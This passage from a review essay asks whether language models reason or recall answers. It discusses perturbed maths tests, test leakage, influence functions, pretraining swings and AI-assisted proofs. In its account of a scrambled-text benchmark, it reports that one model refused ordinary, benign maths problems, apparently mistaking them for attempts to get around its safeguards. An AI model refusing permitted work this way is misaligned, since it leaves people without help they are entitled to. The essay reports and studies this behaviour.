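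The kind of error also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced numbers at random, so at moderate noise levels the correct step was still the most common one, and greedy decoding would usually recover it. Traces from other problems contain no relevant step, but a model can learn to ignore them if all are irrelevant. Deliberately false mathematics may be harder to ignore because it looks relevant, and the model can learn false methods from it and then use them. A false rule applied consistently would be a coherent error, and Krestnikov's models learned coherent errors about as readily as correct algebra.

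Because of these differences, a noise limit found in one experiment may not hold in another. The 20% figure applies to wrong final entities in two-step chains, and the 10% figure applies to sentences at the start of a trace. Neither establishes a safe proportion of faulty solutions in a large model's training data.

### What an invalid trace leaves open

The table compares how each design tests the answer, the trace and the computation.

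| Study | Answer | Trace | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Compared with the correct sum | Compared with the correct step | Tested by changing the step |
| Puduppully and colleagues | Compared with the true value | Checked by a program | Not tested directly |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Path checked by a program | Replayed by a program | Not tested directly |
| Chandra and colleagues | Checked automatically | A few training examples read by hand | Not tested |
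| Yao and colleagues | Compared with the correct entity | Intermediate entity known | Examined through internal activations |

Yao and colleagues looked for the intermediate entity inside their models and replaced activations to see which ones affected the answer. In models trained with written steps, they found one stage that identified the intermediate entity and another that used it to find the final entity. This is more direct evidence of a two-step computation than a well-written trace, although the models were small and the facts were invented.

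A common objection to drawing conclusions from invalid traces is that the model may have reasoned correctly without writing its reasoning down. Puduppully and colleagues accept this, and their results support it. The model that wrote about canned peas solved almost all of the 1,948 test problems with up to four operations. Its traces contained nothing relevant, and the quantities varied between problems, so it could not have succeeded by repeating a common answer. Its answers must have depended on the premises in the problems, which is good evidence of reasoning under the operational definition used earlier.

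The same defence is weaker for the hardest problems, where many correct answers followed a visible mistake that happened to leave the value unchanged or was cancelled by a later zero. The model might have worked out the right answer separately, but luck explains these cases just as well. Changing only the zero to another number would help distinguish the two explanations, because only a model that relied on the mistaken step should then get the answer wrong.

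## Telling reasoning from recall in large models

Puduppully and colleagues generated every problem their models trained on, so they knew the test problems were new. Researchers rarely have that advantage with a leading model, because its pretraining corpus is usually secret and may contain a public test many times, reworded and with solutions. They have to infer from other evidence whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out.

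### Changing a familiar problem

If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, changing the numbers should make it fail. Two studies from 2024 applied this idea to GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. For GSM1k, researchers wrote new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored lower on these than on the originals, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 new sets of names and numbers. Accuracy consistently fell across 25 models, which they took as a sign of limited logical reasoning. They also found that adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, a result cited in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

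Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the new names and numbers and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis accounted for the fact that the 50 versions of a problem tend to be about equally hard and so are not independent evidence. Some of the other drops may still be real, because with only 100 original problems, the score of a model that solves 80% of them has a standard error of about four percentage points, which could make a small effect undetectable.

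The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this with

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n,$$

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits in the problem. A problem with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 scores about 4.5, and changing 300 to 3,000 raises the score to 5.5. Allowing for the size of the numbers explained half of the remaining significant cases. A model that sets up a problem correctly and then slips in a long multiplication has made an arithmetic error, which doesn't suggest that it had memorised the original.

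For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats. In two of these formats, the model wrote a Python function and a computer did the arithmetic. The original result is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than it seemed. But all 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows how current models behave.

More recent results are mixed. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites the story in a problem but keeps the calculations and answer, so larger numbers can't explain a drop in accuracy. Fourteen models still did consistently worse on the rewritten problems, although some of the new stories may have been harder to follow. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The stronger models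 handled most changes in wording and format. Only GPT-4o mini, a small older model, collapsed when the prompt contained irrelevant material.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and made them hard to read without changing their content. Its 13 alterations included reversing the order of the words and writing the text back and forth across a grid. When the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Claude refused to answer, possibly mistaking the scrambled text for an attempt to get around its safeguards.

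Some of the remaining failures probably came from decoding rather than mathematics. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down. A high score also doesn't rule out recall, because the answers stayed the same and a model that decoded a problem could recognise it and recall the answer. Changing the numbers prevents this but can make the arithmetic harder, so the two kinds of test are more informative together.

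### Right once and right every time

A model might solve a changed problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in each of its 136 families of four differ only in details such as names, layout or clause order. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

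The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If it is right in $c_j$ of its six attempts at question $j$, this chance is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Under this strict measure, a model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family scores only 5/15, or 33%. The table compares the results with the score expected if a model's errors were equally likely on every question and attempt, which is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power.

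| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

The five best models averaged about 86% on the strict measure, well below their single-try scores of 96–98% but far above what they would have scored if their errors were random. Their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

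These models usually had the skill that a question required. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three versions combined. Under the operational definition used earlier, a change that doesn't affect the logic of a problem shouldn't have such a large effect.

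However, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often about position, direction or the number of objects. A model that miscounts objects may still reason correctly from its count. Only 8% of wrong answers clearly looked like recall, meaning that the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose key detail had changed or accepted a false premise. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

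Extra reasoning also helped more with text than with pictures. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A model that had memorised the answers to the mathematical tasks would not need the extra steps. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer. The previous section described the reverse, correct answers with invalid traces.

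The scores don't represent performance on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People also made mistakes. They answered the first question in each family correctly on 90.8% of single attempts, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody measured how consistently people would have answered all 16 times.

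### Leaked tests and misleading gains

Models are much more likely to recall answers when a test has been public for years. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for test leakage by giving models only the beginning of a problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, then correctly answered 7. The model could not have derived the question from the prompt, which did not mention $2^{24}$.

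The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models reproduced problems from the older tests but none from the two newest, which is strong evidence that the older tests leaked. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. Its answers included coherent reasoning, probably because the web contains worked solutions as well as problems. On a leaked test, coherent reasoning is weak evidence that a model reasoned, because it may have memorised the solution too. The leakage of AIME 2024 also matters for *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*,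 because half of its tests used AIME 2024 problems. A model that has not memorised a problem word for word could still remember its answer, so a reproduction rate of 0% does not prove that a test has not leaked.

Leakage can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on mathematics tests after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama 3.1 gained little or got worse. Part of the Qwen model's gain came from learning the expected answer format. Before this training, the model had scored much better without the chat format that the test normally used.

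They think random rewards also helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. The training method limits how far one update should change a token's probability, here to 20% in either direction. When random rewards push the probability outside that range, later updates tend to push it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the corrections roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so the only corrections are upward. Random rewards therefore reinforce tokens that were already very likely, including those in leaked answers.

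To test the method on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and trained models on those with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Rewarding answers at random gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

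The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from leakage rather than Qwen's mathematical ability. The experiment supports this but doesn't fully establish it, because the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were pure calculation, often with long decimal answers, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. Newly written competition problems would make a fairer comparison. Even so, better scores after training against an automatic checker are good evidence of improved reasoning only if the test problems are new.

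### Tracing answers to training documents

In the tests so far, researchers infer recall from a model's answers. With access to the training corpus, they can instead estimate which documents an answer depended on. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports such estimates for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

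The most direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how its answer changed. Since this is far too expensive, they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document $x$ slightly more weight in training:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $L$ is the training loss on the document, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in the space of parameters $\theta$ in which each changes fastest. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. The score is high if learning from the document would make the answer more probable.

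They scored 5 million passages from the pretraining corpus, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered both the steps and the answer.

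For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those passages had little influence.

Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others too, although the numbers were different. There was usually no such overlap between factual questions, or between control questions that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning. Many of the passages that influenced the slope answers showed how to do the calculation, for instance with a piece of JavaScript that computed $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. For each slope question, at least one of the 100 most influential passages for the larger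 model explained the method.

This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure they could apply to new numbers. It may also help explain why scattered mistakes in web mathematics do limited harm. Thousands of worked examples can share a correct method even if some contain mistakes, and Krestnikov's models similarly learned algebra from data with random errors. Ruis and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their factual results suggest a greater risk for disputed facts, because when an answer depends on passages stating the fact, the model has no separate procedure to correct them.

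The study covered only a random sample of the corpus, so if the models relied on a few rare passages for each reasoning question, it would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think such reliance is unlikely for arithmetic this simple, partly because the passages they found were so relevant. The method also ignored post-training, treated part of the network as fixed and relied on several approximations. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing the highest-scoring passages and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, so the scores reflect real effects.

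*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) later applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that hard mathematics and coding problems contributed most to mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks contributed most to reasoning about code. An attribution method might favour passages that merely resemble the question. To test for this, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) planted invented facts in the training data, along with an equal number of lookalike documents that don't contain the answer.

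Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on simple abstract procedures before ordinary text made later learning faster and improved results in language, code and informal mathematics. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), researchers controlled everything an artificial model learned in pretraining, then trained it further with rewards. The model combined steps it had learned into strategies that its pretraining had only weakly supported. This required pretraining data that showed the steps organised into procedures, as isolated facts were not enough. On this evidence, a model can depend heavily on its corpus and still produce a solution that the corpus does not contain.

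### What is true and what sounds true

A model that has learned a correct procedure may not always use it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) tested copies of open models saved at many points during pretraining, using prompts in which a shallow pattern and the intended task led to different answers. In one test, the prompt listed solved arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 60. After three examples, a model that continued the pattern would answer 4, while one that did the subtraction would answer 8.

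The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 had an accuracy of 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Accuracy fell and recovered within about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training text up to that point. The overall frequencies in the training data could hardly have changed in that time, so frequency matching over the whole corpus does not explain the swing.

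Another test checked whether models judged claims by their truth or by their plausibility. The examples in the prompt were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that judged claims by how true they sounded would do badly. Performance again rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

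These prompts are ambiguous, which makes a low score harder to interpret. The solved subtraction problems fit both subtracting and adding one to the last answer, and the obvious claims fit both judging whether a claim is true and judging whether it sounds true. A model that followed the second rule in either case might still have been able to give the right answer. The tests therefore show which rule a model tends to pick up from examples more than whether it can subtract or tell true claims from false ones.

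The researchers found similar swings in four other tests:

- When the examples labelled positive film reviews as negative and the reverse, models sometimes adopted the new labels and sometimes kept the usual ones.
- When every example had the same answer, models sometimes repeated it for a new question with a different one.
- On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as one about the price of a bat and a ball, the larger OLMo model switched between intuition and calculation. The 7-billion-parameter version mostly gave the intuitive answer on two of the three puzzles.
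- Given about 90 ordinary biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, the larger model could name him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Accuracy on ten ordinary tests stayed stable, so the models were not generally unstable. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they were not just small changes that tipped the model from one answer to another. A single further training step made almost no difference, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging five saved copies reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models used the intended rule more often but showed the same behaviour on harder tasks, and the swings also appeared in Apertus, another family of open models.

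The researchers suggest that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data can determine which method wins. In a small test, they continued training a copy of OLMo 3 on the parts of its data that had helped it do the sums, or on those that had favoured the counting pattern. With each selection, the model consistently favoured the expected method, while randomly chosen data made its behaviour swing more. This supports the idea that the data plays a role, but only for one arithmetic test.

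The differences between saved copies of a model could persist after post-training. A copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens did better on the tests than one saved at 4.9 trillion. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier copy scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. Fine-tuning on insecure code also made some copies more misaligned and others slightly less so. This could be one reason studies of emergent misalignment disagree, since each model they tested was a single snapshot from its training.

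The swings were also specific to the material. On the reversed labels, performance on one set of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 with performance on another. A model that reasons well on one test at one moment may therefore rely on a shallow pattern in a similar test. But most of the tests did not let the models write out their reasoning, and none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters. Current chatbots that reason at length may have more chance to notice that a tempting answer is wrong.

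### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence against recall is a correct answer that nobody had found before. Kelly and colleagues contrast the elementary mistakes in their study with two recent results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and of a more general version. AI played a major part in both results, and both have versions that a computer can check step by step.

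A model could not have copied these proofs from its pretraining corpus, because they did not yet exist. Source inference would not have been enough either, since no reliable author had given the answer. The proofs are far too long to be correct by luck. In the mathematics problems discussed earlier, a wrong step could still lead to the right answer if a later multiplication by zero removed the error, but a proof checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow. The conclusion therefore depends on the premises through valid steps, which is the central requirement of the operational definition.

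The corpus still supplied the problem statements, decades of partial results and the field's standard techniques. Combining these in a new way counts as reasoning, and it fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that models learn procedures from their training documents.

However, a proof is better evidence of what a system can do at its best than of how reliable a single reply is. A large search with a checker can succeed even if most attempts fail. For example, if each of 10,000 independent attempts had a one in 10,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one attempt, with no checker to reject it if it is wrong.

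A disputed factual question also differs from the Navier–Stokes proof, which starts from equations and definitions that everyone accepts. Whether vaccines cause autism depends on what happened to particular children, which no one can deduce from axioms. The model has to rely on reports of studies, and some of those reports are mistaken or dishonest. Valid reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false answer, as when Churina and colleagues' model explained that helium has four protons.

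The same model could therefore derive a theorem and still answer the vaccine question by repeating the most common claim or imitating a medical website. To find out, researchers could give it conflicting studies about an invented treatment, then change which studies had sound methods while keeping their number, style and stated conclusions the same. If the model's answer followed the better evidence each time, that would show an ability to weigh sources, which a mathematical proof does not test.
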